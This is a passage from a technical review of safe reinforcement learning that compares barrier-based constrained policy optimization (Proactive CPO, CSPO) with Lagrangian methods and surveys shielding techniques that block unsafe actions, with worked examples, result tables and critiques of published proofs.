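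However, a logarithmic barrier gives no penalty for a policy that is already over the limit, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. Belouadah and colleagues therefore list the need for a safe starting policy as a weakness of the method. The barrier would stop a policy that moved in tiny, exact steps, but real updates are larger and cost estimates contain errors, so a policy can jump past it. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests with a limit of 25, Interior-point Policy Optimization ended with an average cost above the limit on eight of nine tasks.

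### Extending the barrier past the limit

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, close this gap with an extended barrier, which Kervadec and colleagues had proposed for neural networks in 2022. (Ning Yang led this work; the Yang behind Projection-Based CPO is someone else.) Close to the limit, the extended barrier turns into a straight line that continues on the unsafe side:

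$$\varphi_\tau(g) = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{1}{\tau}\ln(-g) & \text{if } g \le -\dfrac{1}{\tau^2},\\[2mm] \tau g - \dfrac{1}{\tau}\ln\dfrac{1}{\tau^2} + \dfrac{1}{\tau} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The algorithm subtracts $\varphi_\tau(g)$ from the reward objective. The implied multiplier is again $-1/(\tau g)$ on the safe side. With $\tau = 10$, it rises from 0.1 when the cost is 1 below the limit to 1 at 0.1 below and 10 at 0.01 below. It then stays at 10, however large the violation becomes. The penalty therefore pushes an unsafe policy back towards the limit with strong but constant force, which works only if $\tau$ is larger than the reward the policy gains from each extra unit of cost.

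These multipliers are stronger than they look because the objective measures reward as an average advantage per step but cost over a whole episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a change in the average advantage corresponds to a change in discounted return about 100 times as large. An implied multiplier of 0.005 is therefore equivalent to 0.5 when measured against the return, so the barrier starts to matter well before the cost is within one unit of the limit.

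Proactive CPO also adds an exploration bonus near the limit. Before rescaling, the bonus for an action is proportional to

$$\left|\frac{A_C(s,a)}{(1-\gamma)\,g}\right|,$$

where $A_C$ is the cost advantage from the previous section. Yang and colleagues describe the bonus as encouraging behaviour that stays within the limit, but the absolute value makes it ignore whether an action raises or lowers the cost. In the earlier hazard example, driving ahead has a cost advantage of 3 and turning away has one of −1, so driving ahead earns three times the unscaled bonus. The 2025 version adds that the bonus applies only when the policy's direction reduces cost, but the formula does not contain this condition.

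Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) published a revised version under the same title at the AAAI conference. It drops the sentence and changes when the bonus applies. In the 2025 formula, the bonus stays on however far the cost rises above the limit, whereas the 2026 bonus fades as the cost moves away from the limit in either direction.

The bonus also weakens the theoretical guarantee. The *duality gap* is the difference between the value of the penalized problem and the reward of the best permitted policy. For Proactive CPO, Yang and colleagues bound it by

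$$\frac{m}{\tau} + \eta\sum_i I_i^{\max},$$

where $I_i^{\max}$ is the largest possible bonus for constraint $i$ and $\eta$ is the weight of the bonus. A larger $\tau$ shrinks the first term, which is the same as in Interior-point Policy Optimization, but not the second. Since the algorithm sets $\eta$ so that the largest bonus equals a chosen fraction of the largest objective value, the second term can easily exceed the first.

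After computing the gradients of the reward, barrier and bonus, Proactive CPO takes the longest step its trust region allows. The barrier affects the direction of this step but not its length. The line search then checks only the KL divergence, whereas CPO's also checks the surrogate cost. If the policy's cost is 2 below the limit and one step can change it by 8, Proactive CPO can cross the limit in a single update, even with exact measurements. It anticipates violations only from how close the current cost is to the limit, without predicting the next policy's cost.

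### Results on four running and walking robots

Yang and colleagues trained four robots on Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks, where each step above the speed limit has a cost of 1. They set each cost limit at half the cost of an agent trained without constraints. The resulting limits range from 250 to 465, far above the usual 25, and allow the robots to speed for roughly a quarter to a half of a 1,000-step episode. The table, taken from the paper's 2026 version, shows average return and cost over six runs with 95 percent intervals.

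| Robot (cost limit) | | Proactive CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | Interior-point Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | Return | 1,342 ± 59 | 1,307 ± 164 | 1,096 ± 27 |
| | Cost | 239 ± 3 | 259 ± 40 | 247 ± 10 |
| Walker (333) | Return | 3,572 ± 271 | 2,785 ± 543 | 3,138 ± 192 |
| | Cost | 313 ± 18 | 295 ± 61 | 344 ± 8 |
| Ant (465) | Return | 3,752 ± 228 | 3,444 ± 374 | 3,966 ± 193 |
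| | Cost | 449 ± 8 | 467 ± 110 | 505 ± 25 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | Return | 3,747 ± 167 | 3,303 ± 1,634 | 3,835 ± 427 |
| | Cost | 432 ± 16 | 515 ± 294 | 476 ± 29 |

Of the three methods, only Proactive CPO has its whole cost interval below the limit on every robot. The older barrier method had higher returns on Ant and HalfCheetah but exceeded the limit on both. The evidence that Proactive CPO improves returns is weaker, since its return intervals overlap with those of TRPO-Lagrangian on all four robots. The two methods differ most clearly in how much their cost varied between runs.

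Costs can also stay steady without a logarithmic barrier. APPO, another method in the comparison, adds a quadratic penalty to a Lagrange multiplier, and its cost intervals were between ±4 and ±8. However, it slightly exceeded the cost limit on Walker and earned less reward than Proactive CPO on every robot.

TRPO-Lagrangian may also have been at a disadvantage. Its multiplier started at 0 and could not rise above 2, so the penalty could not keep growing during a long violation. The implied multiplier in Proactive CPO could reach 20, the default value of $\tau$. A higher cap might have reduced violations in some TRPO-Lagrangian runs, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

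In a further test of the trained agents with ten new random seeds, Proactive CPO's average cost was slightly above the limits on Hopper (252.5) and Ant (465.9) and within them on the other two robots. TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit on three of the four, though its return on HalfCheetah was about a quarter lower than Proactive CPO's. A small margin during training therefore does not guarantee an average cost within the limit in later use.

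One drawback of the barrier is that it leaves part of the cost limit unused. In the main comparison, Proactive CPO left 3 to 6 percent of the limit unused on the four robots. On two circle-running tasks with a limit of 100, it left about 11 percent unused but still earned slightly more reward on average than the competing methods. As with the older method, raising $\tau$ increased both reward and cost. Yang and colleagues also trained with limits at 25 and 75 percent of the unconstrained cost, and their learning curves show that the method adapted to both.

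### Two claims about Lagrangian methods

Yang and colleagues justify their barrier partly by arguing that the Lagrangian method applies no penalty while a policy is within the limit. This is true only while the multiplier is zero, as it is when their baseline starts training. Once violations have raised the multiplier, it penalizes cost both below and above the limit. In the careful-and-hasty example, a multiplier of 0.2 applies the same penalty per unit of cost whether the cost is 20 or 30.

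An ordinary multiplier does not *grow* as a safe policy approaches the limit, and here a barrier does offer something new. APPO offers a milder version of the same thing. As Belouadah and colleagues explain, an augmented Lagrangian method of this kind has an effective multiplier of

$$\max(0,\ \lambda + \sigma g),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the quadratic penalty. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the penalty begins 5 units below the limit, reaches 1 at the limit and 2 at 5 units above it. Just inside the limit it is weaker than an ordinary multiplier of 1 would be, but it rises with the cost, like the proportional term of a PID controller.

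The other claim concerns total violations. Let $V_P(T)$ and $V_L(T)$ be the sums of the positive excesses over $T$ updates for Proactive CPO and for a Lagrangian method. Yang and colleagues state that for any initial policy

$$V_P(T) \le V_L(T) - \Delta(T),$$

where $\Delta(T)$ is positive and grows without bound. This cannot be true in general. If a Lagrangian run never breaks the limit, $V_L(T)$ is zero, so Proactive CPO would need a negative total, which is impossible for a sum of positive excesses. Such runs can occur, as on the two easy CRAX tasks where even an agent that ignored cost stayed within the limit. The claim also fails whenever a Lagrangian run has some early violations and then stays safe, because $\Delta(T)$ eventually exceeds the fixed total.

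The proof in the appendix of Yang et al. (2025) has several errors. It concludes that Proactive CPO's next policy must have a lower cost because the method's guaranteed minimum improvement is higher. But a higher guaranteed minimum does not imply a larger actual improvement, and the improvement is in each method's penalized objective, which also includes reward. The proof also assumes that the average violation of Lagrangian methods never shrinks to zero, although Müller et al. and Stradi et al. had already proved that it does for some multiplier methods in small decision problems.

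The algebra also drops a factor of $\tau$ for policies at or near the limit, where the minimum for Proactive CPO contains the term $-\tau m d$ in one line and $-md$ in the next. With $\tau = 20$, one constraint and a limit of 250, the missing factor adds 4,750 to the supposed cost advantage at every update, although an episode of 1,000 steps cannot cost more than 1,000. The experiments may still show a real advantage on the tested tasks, but Yang and colleagues report safety during training as learning curves, without totals that would test the claim.

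### CSPO scales its correction to the slope

CSPO keeps the ordinary multiplier and strengthens it during a violation. Belouadah and colleagues start from the shortest change in the policy's parameters that would bring the cost back to the limit. If the cost were a straight-line function of the parameters, the length of this change would be

$$\frac{g}{\|\nabla g\|},$$

where $\|\nabla g\|$ is the steepness of the cost. Where the cost is steep, a small change is enough and a larger one would overshoot. Where it is flat, the policy has to move further. To allow for noise, CSPO aims to remove only a fraction $\alpha$ of the excess. It does this by adding the term $\frac{\alpha}{2}w\,[g]_+^2$ to the loss, where $[g]_+$ is $g$ if positive and zero otherwise. The effective multiplier becomes

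$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,w\,[g]_+, \qquad w = \frac{1}{\|\nabla g\|^2},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and an excess of 20, the multiplier increases by 0.1 if the gradient norm is 10 and by 2.5 if the norm is 2. Multiplying each increase by its norm gives parameter changes of length 1 and 5. Either change would lower the cost by 10 if the linear estimate were exact and the algorithm took the full step. In practice, the algorithm takes many small steps and combines the correction with the reward gradient.

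CSPO's correction applies at full strength as soon as there is an excess and disappears as soon as the excess does. Because the correction is zero for all safe policies, it doesn't change which policy is best. Belouadah and colleagues prove that the same policies satisfy the standard conditions for a constrained optimum in the original problem and the CSPO problem. A fixed barrier, by contrast, always moves the solution some way inside the limit.

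CSPO can respond to a predicted violation before the new policy has collected any data, because it recalculates $g$ for the changed policy during an update, using a surrogate cost much like CPO's. If the measured cost is 24 and the limit is 25, the correction is zero at first, but it can start midway through the update if the surrogate cost rises above 25. Proactive CPO's barrier, as implemented, responds only to the current policy's distance from the limit.

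Belouadah and colleagues prove that, with the correction, a sufficiently small step reduces the violation $g$ if $g$ is above roughly $\delta/\alpha$, where $\delta$ is the product of the largest reward and cost slopes. Below that threshold, the reward's effect on the update can outweigh the correction, and the ordinary multiplier has to reduce the remaining violation. A larger $\alpha$ lowers the threshold. In experiments on PointGoal, it also brought the cost back down sooner but temporarily reduced the reward.

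### How quickly CSPO returns to the limit

Belouadah and colleagues propose three measures of how a method handles violations. They divide training into epochs of 20,000 steps, or 20 full-length episodes, and call an epoch unsafe if its average cost is above the limit.

- *Time to safety* is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the limit.
- *Reward preservation* is the return after the recovery divided by the return before it.
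- *Violation frequency* is the share of unsafe epochs, counted after the first 30 percent of training.

The CSPO study trained CSPO and 11 other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks for ten million steps, with five runs each and a limit of 25. It reports the recovery measures in detail for six of the methods, and the table compares three of those.

| Task | Time to safety: CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | APPO | Unsafe epochs: CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | APPO |
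|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 66 | 112 | 116 |
| PointButton | 3.7 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 104 | 83 | 145 |
| CarGoal | 4.2 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 117 | 141 | 135 |
| CarButton | 4.5 | 11.8 | 5.0 | 116 | 214 | 142 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 14.0 | 4.6 | 123 | 122 | 139 |
| Humanoid | 4.9 | 9.7 | 4.2 | 101 | 140 | 135 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 26.3 | 3.2 | 40 | 110 | 84 |
| Hopper | 2.3 | 20.7 | 3.0 | 13 | 83 | 129 |
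| Swimmer | 4.4 | 8.7 | 5.2 | 20 | 28 | 25 |

(Belouadah and colleagues label the last three columns as numbers of violations. They must be unsafe epochs, because for some methods that many separate violations of average length would not fit into the 500 epochs of training.)

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian and a PID-controlled version of PPO on all nine tasks, but APPO recovered faster than CSPO on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. CSPO had the fewest unsafe epochs of the six methods on five tasks. Faster recovery didn't always mean fewer unsafe epochs, though. On Ant, CSPO had as many as PPO-Lagrangian. Dividing the number of unsafe epochs by the time to safety suggests about 24 short violations for CSPO and nine long ones for PPO-Lagrangian.

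The methods differ little in reward preservation. CSPO's values were between 0.91 and 1.01, and most of the other methods' values were also close to 1. The measure becomes unreliable when the return is near zero. On CarButton, for example, CSPO's return was 0.70, and its reward preservation was 1.005 with a standard deviation of 0.347.

None of the three measures reflects the size of a violation, so an average cost of 26 counts the same as 260. Violation frequency also excludes the first 150 epochs, when an untrained agent is likely to cause the most harm. Time to safety is defined only for violations that end, and even a time of three epochs means about 60 episodes with a policy whose average cost is above the limit.

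CSPO's average cost was within the limit on all nine tasks. On the four navigation tasks, it also had the highest return of the methods that met the limit. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS had a higher return than CSPO (2,871 versus 2,008), and both met the limit. Belouadah and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 0.85 for robots with speed limits and 0.3 for navigation, whereas the main settings they list for the other methods do not change with the task. They also tried choosing $\alpha$ automatically, which controlled costs similarly but did not consistently improve the reward.

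The CSPO paper attributes CSPO's lead over APPO to scaling the correction by the cost's slope, since CSPO without this scaling resembles APPO. The two still differ, though, because APPO's penalty starts before the limit. A separate analysis of CSPO's recoveries gives more direct evidence that the scaling has an effect. On Humanoid, recovery took 2.3 epochs where the cost was flat and 6.2 where it was steep. This fits the design, which corrects more gently where the cost is steep, but steepness may also make recovery harder for other reasons.

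### Noise and unsafe starting policies

A steep barrier is sensitive to measurement errors. Proactive CPO collected 10,000 steps per update, or ten full-length episodes. If the costs of single episodes have a standard deviation of 10, the average over ten episodes has a typical error of about 3. If the limit is 25 and the true average cost is 23, the measured average might then be 20 or 26. With $\tau = 20$, the implied multiplier is 0.01 for a measurement of 20 and 20 for a measurement of 26, a 2,000-fold difference for the same policy. With a learning rate of 0.035, the same error of 3 changes an ordinary multiplier by only about 0.1.

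A gentler barrier is less sensitive to noise but gives up more reward. With $\tau = 1$, the policy in the careful-and-hasty example settles at a cost of 20 and gives up 1 unit of reward out of 14. Measuring that cost as 3 too low or 3 too high gives an implied multiplier of 0.125 or 0.5, respectively. The size of the unused margin therefore depends partly on how many episodes the algorithm can run per update, since more episodes reduce the measurement error.

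CSPO is sensitive to noise in both the cost and its gradient. Random errors usually make the measured gradient longer than the true one. If the true norm is 2 and the error adds a component of length 10 at a right angle, the measured norm is about 10.2. This makes the weight $w$ 26 times too small and reduces the correction in the earlier example from 2.5 to about 0.1. Noise can therefore weaken the correction in flat regions, where CSPO is meant to correct most strongly. Belouadah and colleagues limit the range of $w$ and average it over successive updates, but they acknowledge that the method depends on accurate gradients and may do worse when costs are rare or change abruptly.

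Unlike the original logarithmic barrier, Proactive CPO and CSPO can start from an unsafe policy. This rarely matters in a speed-limit task, because an untrained robot can barely move. In navigation, however, a robot with random weights may begin inside a hazard, too late for a barrier to prevent the violation. The extended barrier then acts as a fixed penalty of strength $\tau$. CSPO's correction grows with the excess over the limit, and its ordinary multiplier keeps rising while the violation lasts.

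### Missing comparisons

Proactive CPO and CSPO have apparently never been tested against each other. Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with PID control, CPO, C-TRPO and PCPO, which here means the older Projection-Based CPO. Yang and colleagues compared Proactive CPO with four methods in 2025 and added APPO and Interior-point Policy Optimization in 2026, but they left out PID control, CPO and C-TRPO. The missing PID baseline matters most, because they cite Stooke and colleagues on the slow response of multipliers but don't test the controller designed to fix it.

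PID control might not have been a strong competitor. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests it earned only 6.4 on PointGoal, where CSPO earned 23.8, but their list of settings gives no controller gains, so it's hard to tell whether they tuned it well. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) compares ordinary and PID multipliers with one based on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates unknown influences on a system and compensates for them. With PPO, the PID version violated the limit less often than the ordinary multiplier on CarButton and RacecarGoal but more often on CarCircle and RacecarPush. The ADRC version had the lowest violation rate on all four tasks. On CarButton its rate was 50 percent, compared with 85 percent for PID and 90 percent for the ordinary multiplier. Changing how the multiplier responds can therefore reduce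 violations substantially without a barrier.

Both papers test five of the same baselines (APPO, CUP, EPO, FOCOPS and Interior-point Policy Optimization), but these can't be used to compare the two sets of results. Yang and colleagues allowed an average cost of 250 to 465 on their running and walking robots, at least ten times Belouadah and colleagues' limit of 25. Proactive CPO also uses the trust region of TRPO, whereas CSPO builds on PPO, so even under equal limits, a difference in results could come from the underlying algorithm.

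## Shields that block unsafe actions before they are taken

A shield checks each action before the agent takes it, whereas CPO, CSPO and the barrier methods control a policy's average cost. A shield with a correct model of the environment can keep the agent safe from the first step of training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute a shield from a written safety rule.

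### From a rule to a blocked action

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Every second, the agent decides whether to open or close the inflow valve, and it tries to use as little heating energy as possible. It has to learn how energy use depends on the water level. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

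Alshiekh and colleagues express this rule in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events:

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{level}>0)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}(\text{level}<100)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}\big((\text{open}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\text{closed})\to(\mathbf{XX}\,\text{closed}\wedge\mathbf{XXX}\,\text{closed})\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", and each $\mathbf{X}$ means "one second later". The third part requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds, and a fourth part imposes the same delay after opening.

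The shield also needs an *abstraction*, a simplified model of how the water level can change from one second to the next. The abstraction may include changes that never happen in the real tank, but it must not leave out any that do. The abstraction can omit the heater because the rule doesn't mention energy. A shield can therefore stay small even when the full learning problem is large.

The algorithm then combines the rule and the abstraction into a game between the agent and the environment. Each second, the environment picks any change in the water level that the abstraction permits, and the agent picks a valve position. The agent loses if it breaks the rule. The tank's game has 602 states, and the algorithm looks for those from which the agent can avoid ever losing. It starts with all states that don't break the rule and repeatedly removes any state in which every action might lead outside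 the remaining set, until no such states are left.

Suppose the valve is open and the level is 3 litres. If the agent closes the valve, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, and the level could fall to 2, 1 and then 0. The state with 1 litre and one more second of waiting is ruled out first, because the tank could be empty a second later. The state with 2 litres and two more seconds is ruled out next, because it can lead to the first. Closing the valve at 3 litres leads straight to that second state, so the shield blocks it. The level might stay at 3, since the outflow can be zero, but the shield has to allow for the worst case. At 4 litres, at least 1 litre would remain after three seconds, so the agent may close the valve.

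Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres per second. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, the highest level from which the tank is sure to stay below 100. Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield blocks no more than it has to. Each blocked action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction, whatever the agent did afterwards.

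### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. The agent then faces an ordinary decision problem in which the unsafe actions don't exist. Learning algorithms that converge on ordinary problems therefore still converge, provided the agent can also observe the shield's state, such as how long a valve must stay closed.

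A *post-posed* shield lets the agent propose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. This also works with a finished policy that knows nothing about the shield. During training, however, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from a replaced action. Suppose the level is 96 litres, the agent proposes to open the valve, and the shield keeps it closed. The resulting reward belongs to the closed valve. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to score the proposal to open it:

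- The agent can record a penalty for opening the valve. It then learns that this is a bad choice without ever having flooded the tank.
- The agent can record the reward it actually received. Opening the valve at 96 litres then looks as good as keeping it closed, because the shield turns both choices into the same action.

The shield has to stay in place after training in both cases. In the first case, a penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids the penalized action. In the second, unsafe proposals can become part of the best policy.

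The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. If the first two choices are unsafe, the agent learns about three actions in one step. If all the choices are unsafe, the shield has to pick a replacement. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, point out that shields commonly pick a random safe action or use a fixed fallback controller, regardless of how the choice affects later rewards. Their shield compares the safe actions by simulating safe continuations. In grid worlds, looking only a few steps ahead could be enough to find the best path.

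### The first experiments and the limits of the guarantee

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of task. Each shield for which they report a computation time took two seconds or less to compute. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. One grid also had bombs that the robot was not allowed to stay on for more than two steps in a row, and the other had a moving opponent. Only the unshielded agents received negative rewards for breaking the rules. The shielded agents also tended to learn faster, but in the grid with the opponent, only the agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalties for unsafe proposals found the best path.

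In a driving task, an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In a water tank task, agents with and without a shield found the best policy, but the shielded agents needed much less time. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before it ran out of oxygen and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The shield prevented all violations of these two rules and left the agent's score about the same.

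In Seaquest, the shield's guarantee covers only the two rules about oxygen and divers, so a shielded submarine can still collide with an enemy. The shield also read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, whereas the agent's only input was the screen. A shield on a physical machine would have to get such information from sensors.

The proof also holds only if the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. The agent automatically wins the game if the environment does something the abstraction rules out, so the shield does not guard against that case. If a faulty pump delivered 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102.

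A more cautious abstraction protects against such errors but restricts the agent more. If the designer knew only that the inflow was at most 5 litres per second, the shield would have to block opening the valve above 84 litres. If the real maximum were 2 litres per second, the shield would needlessly block opening the valve between 85 and 93 litres, even if the most efficient policy required it.

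The theoretical results on zero violation required the learner to know a strictly safe policy in advance, whereas a shield requires a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues call this requirement the main downside of their approach but argue that it is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the environment's state.

### Allowing a small chance of harm

A strict shield blocks any action that could lead to harm, however unlikely. In traffic or on a slippery floor, this may leave the agent with almost no allowed actions. Probabilistic shields instead calculate how likely each action is to lead to harm and block only the riskier ones.

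Probabilistic shields usually compute risk over a fixed number of steps, because over an unlimited future the probability of an eventual accident is often 1 whatever the agent does, and errors in the model add up. For each action, the shield computes the highest probability of staying safe over the next $k$ steps, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible after that action.

Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 of staying safe, and the shield requires at least 0.9 times the best value. The cut-off is 0.891, so the shield blocks only the third action. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, apply their threshold to the probability of harm instead. They allow an action only if $\delta$ times its probability of harm is no larger than the smallest probability of harm among the actions. With $\delta = 0.9$, this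 gives a much stricter shield:

| Action | Probability of staying safe | At least 0.891? | Probability of harm | 0.9 × harm at most 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | Allowed | 0.01 | Allowed |
| Second | 0.95 | Allowed | 0.05 | Blocked |
| Third | 0.60 | Blocked | 0.40 | Blocked |

The designer would have to lower $\delta$ to 0.2 for the harm-based rule to allow the second action. If one action is completely safe, the rule blocks every risky action for any positive $\delta$.

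A relative threshold always leaves at least one action available, but it doesn't cap the risk. If the safest action has only a 0.50 chance of staying safe, the relative threshold also permits one with a 0.45 chance. Könighofer and colleagues therefore also describe an absolute threshold, such as a 1 percent probability of harm. If no action meets it, the shield permits only the safest one.

If a shield doesn't look far enough ahead, the agent can reach a state where every action is dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues recommend looking further ahead than the interval between one decision and the next.

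### Computing the shield while the agent moves

Alshiekh and colleagues build their shields before training starts, which requires analysing every action in every state. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the environment. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) proposed doing the analysis during operation instead. For example, a robot that enters a factory corridor can't turn until it reaches the other end. While it travels, the shield can calculate where other vehicles might be when it arrives and how risky each turn would be.

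Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which the players race to eat their own apples without colliding. In their 2022 study, looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took up to about three seconds, and the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. For comparison, they cite a similar problem in which computing a shield in advance took about six hours for 10 steps.

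An agent trained with a 15-step shield never lost a training game through a collision. With the shield still in place, it won 96 of 100 test games, while an agent trained and tested without one won 54. However, the method's computing time has no upper limit. If the robot reaches the junction before the analysis finishes, it has to wait, which a car on a motorway can't do.

### Removing the shield after training

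Könighofer and colleagues then tested whether a shielded agent learns to be safe on its own. They trained a neural-network agent to play an aggressive version of Snake in which it could win by cutting off its opponent. Some shields also penalized the agent 100 points for every action they blocked. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
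|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalties | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well. Without it, the agents trained with a shield won 94 to 172 fewer games than the agent trained without one. They also collided more often in tests during training.

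An agent that never crashes during training cannot learn from crashes, so it may come to treat a dangerous turn as a good one. The unshielded agent had many collisions and learned from them to avoid more. Penalizing the shielded agent for blocked actions helped, but not enough. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty may be hard to learn from because it applies to a turn that could lead to a collision several steps later, rather than to the move that directly causes it. If harm during training is unacceptable, it is safer to keep the shield on permanently.

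The penalties worked better for a more cautious agent that earned nothing for cutting off its opponent. They clearly reduced collisions after the shield was removed when combined with the strict shield, which blocked any action with more than a 1 percent risk. But the strict shield also kept this agent away from apples whenever there was slight danger, which gave the opponent time to finish first. During training, the agent earned somewhat more reward with a lenient shield.

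### Rules that change during operation

A delivery robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it goes, and each one adds a rule that the shield must enforce. Computing a new shield every time could take too long. Preparing a shield in advance for every combination of obstacles is impractical, since 20 possible obstacles give about a million combinations.

In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) prepare one shield per obstacle and combine them when needed. At first, the combined shield allows only the actions that all the individual shields allow, which can leave some positions with no allowed action. In a narrow gap, for example, the shield for the left wall might allow only a right turn and the shield for the right wall only a left turn. The algorithm removes such positions, then any actions that could lead to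 them, and repeats until every remaining position has a safe action.

The robot could also be heading for an obstacle beyond the range of its sensors. Corsi and colleagues therefore treat everything the robot can't see as unsafe. The robot keeps using its current shield until a new one covers its position.

In simulated navigation, the robot never hit an obstacle, as the proof implies when the model is correct. Preparing the individual shields took a few minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Computing a new shield from scratch took up to five times as long. The method assumes that obstacles stand still, and updates that take a few seconds would be too slow for a fast vehicle.

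### Why small risks can break an overall limit

A shield that limits the risk of each action doesn't necessarily limit the risk of a whole episode. If the agent makes 100 decisions, each with an independent 1 percent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 63 percent. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examines how a shield could keep this overall probability within a limit and proves that a perfect solution is impossible.

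Their argument uses a small example. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms, each with probability 0.5. Each room has a safe detour and a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the probability of a crash must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one room, whether left or right, meets this limit, but a policy that takes it in both rooms always crashes and so exceeds the limit.

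When the robot is in the left room and chooses the shortcut, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right room. If it allows both shortcuts, it lets the third policy crash every time. If it blocks either one, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit. So a shield that uses only information from the current episode can't both guarantee safety and allow every safe policy.

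Heck and colleagues instead construct shields that are always safe and become more permissive as they gather data. Each shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it checks the actions it blocked and permits one in future if even the riskiest policy it would then allow stays within the limit. In the example, it permits the shortcut in whichever room comes up first and keeps blocking the one in the other room. The update has to wait until the episode ends, because changing the shield earlier can allow unsafe policies.

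These shields were tested on navigation tasks and on a power-management task in which a device must serve requests before its battery runs out. The table shows the results for agents that maximized reward and ignored safety, with a limit of 0.2 on the probability of failure. The threshold shield allows or blocks each action separately, based on how much it adds to the risk. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's actions that the shield let through.

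| Task | Failure without a shield | Strict shield: allowed | Threshold shield: failure, allowed | New online shield: failure, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.125 | 2% | 0.125, 74% | 0.125, 94% |
| Power management | 0.479 | 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.062, 87% |
| Drone, smaller map | 0.240 | 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% |
| Drone, larger map | 0.912 | 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% |

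The strict shield kept the probability of failure at zero but blocked almost every action in the corridor. The threshold shield exceeded the limit on two of the four tasks, where it allowed every action. On the larger drone map, it had a lower failure rate than the online shield and blocked fewer actions, but it does not guarantee safety. In the power-management task, it allowed every action even when the limit was 0.01, whereas the online shield reduced the failure probability to 0.010.

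The new shields can also be too restrictive. For a drone that acted at random on the smaller map, the online shield was no more permissive than the strict one. Storing past decisions took up to about 430 megabytes of extra memory, compared with at most about 14 for the simpler threshold shields. Even so, the online shield could check at least 700 actions per second, including the time for simulation and updates.

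### Shields from uncertain models

Heck and colleagues assume the shield has access to the exact probability of every outcome, but designers usually have to estimate these probabilities from data. If an action has led to no crashes in 100 trials, the simplest estimate of the crash probability is zero, but a 95 percent confidence interval extends to 3.6 percent. After 10,000 trials without a crash, the interval still extends to about 0.04 percent.

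*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield from such intervals. The method samples every action in every state and calculates an interval for the probability of each outcome. It then computes the shield using the most dangerous probabilities within those intervals. If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, which happens with a probability of at least 95 percent in the experiments, every policy the shield allows meets the safety limit.

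The shield gives the agent a risk budget. Before each action, the agent assigns a budget to each possible next state, and the worst-case average of these budgets must not exceed its current budget. In the two-room example, the agent starts with 0.5 and can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right. It may then take the left shortcut but not the right one. Because the agent makes this assignment in advance, the shield can allow either of the two safe policies, which a shield that uses only information from the current episode can't do.

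Uncertainty reduces the budget. If the data show only that the robot enters the left room with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent can assign that room a budget of at most 0.83, since 0.6 × 0.83 is about 0.5. The agent may therefore take the shortcut there in at most 83 percent of cases.

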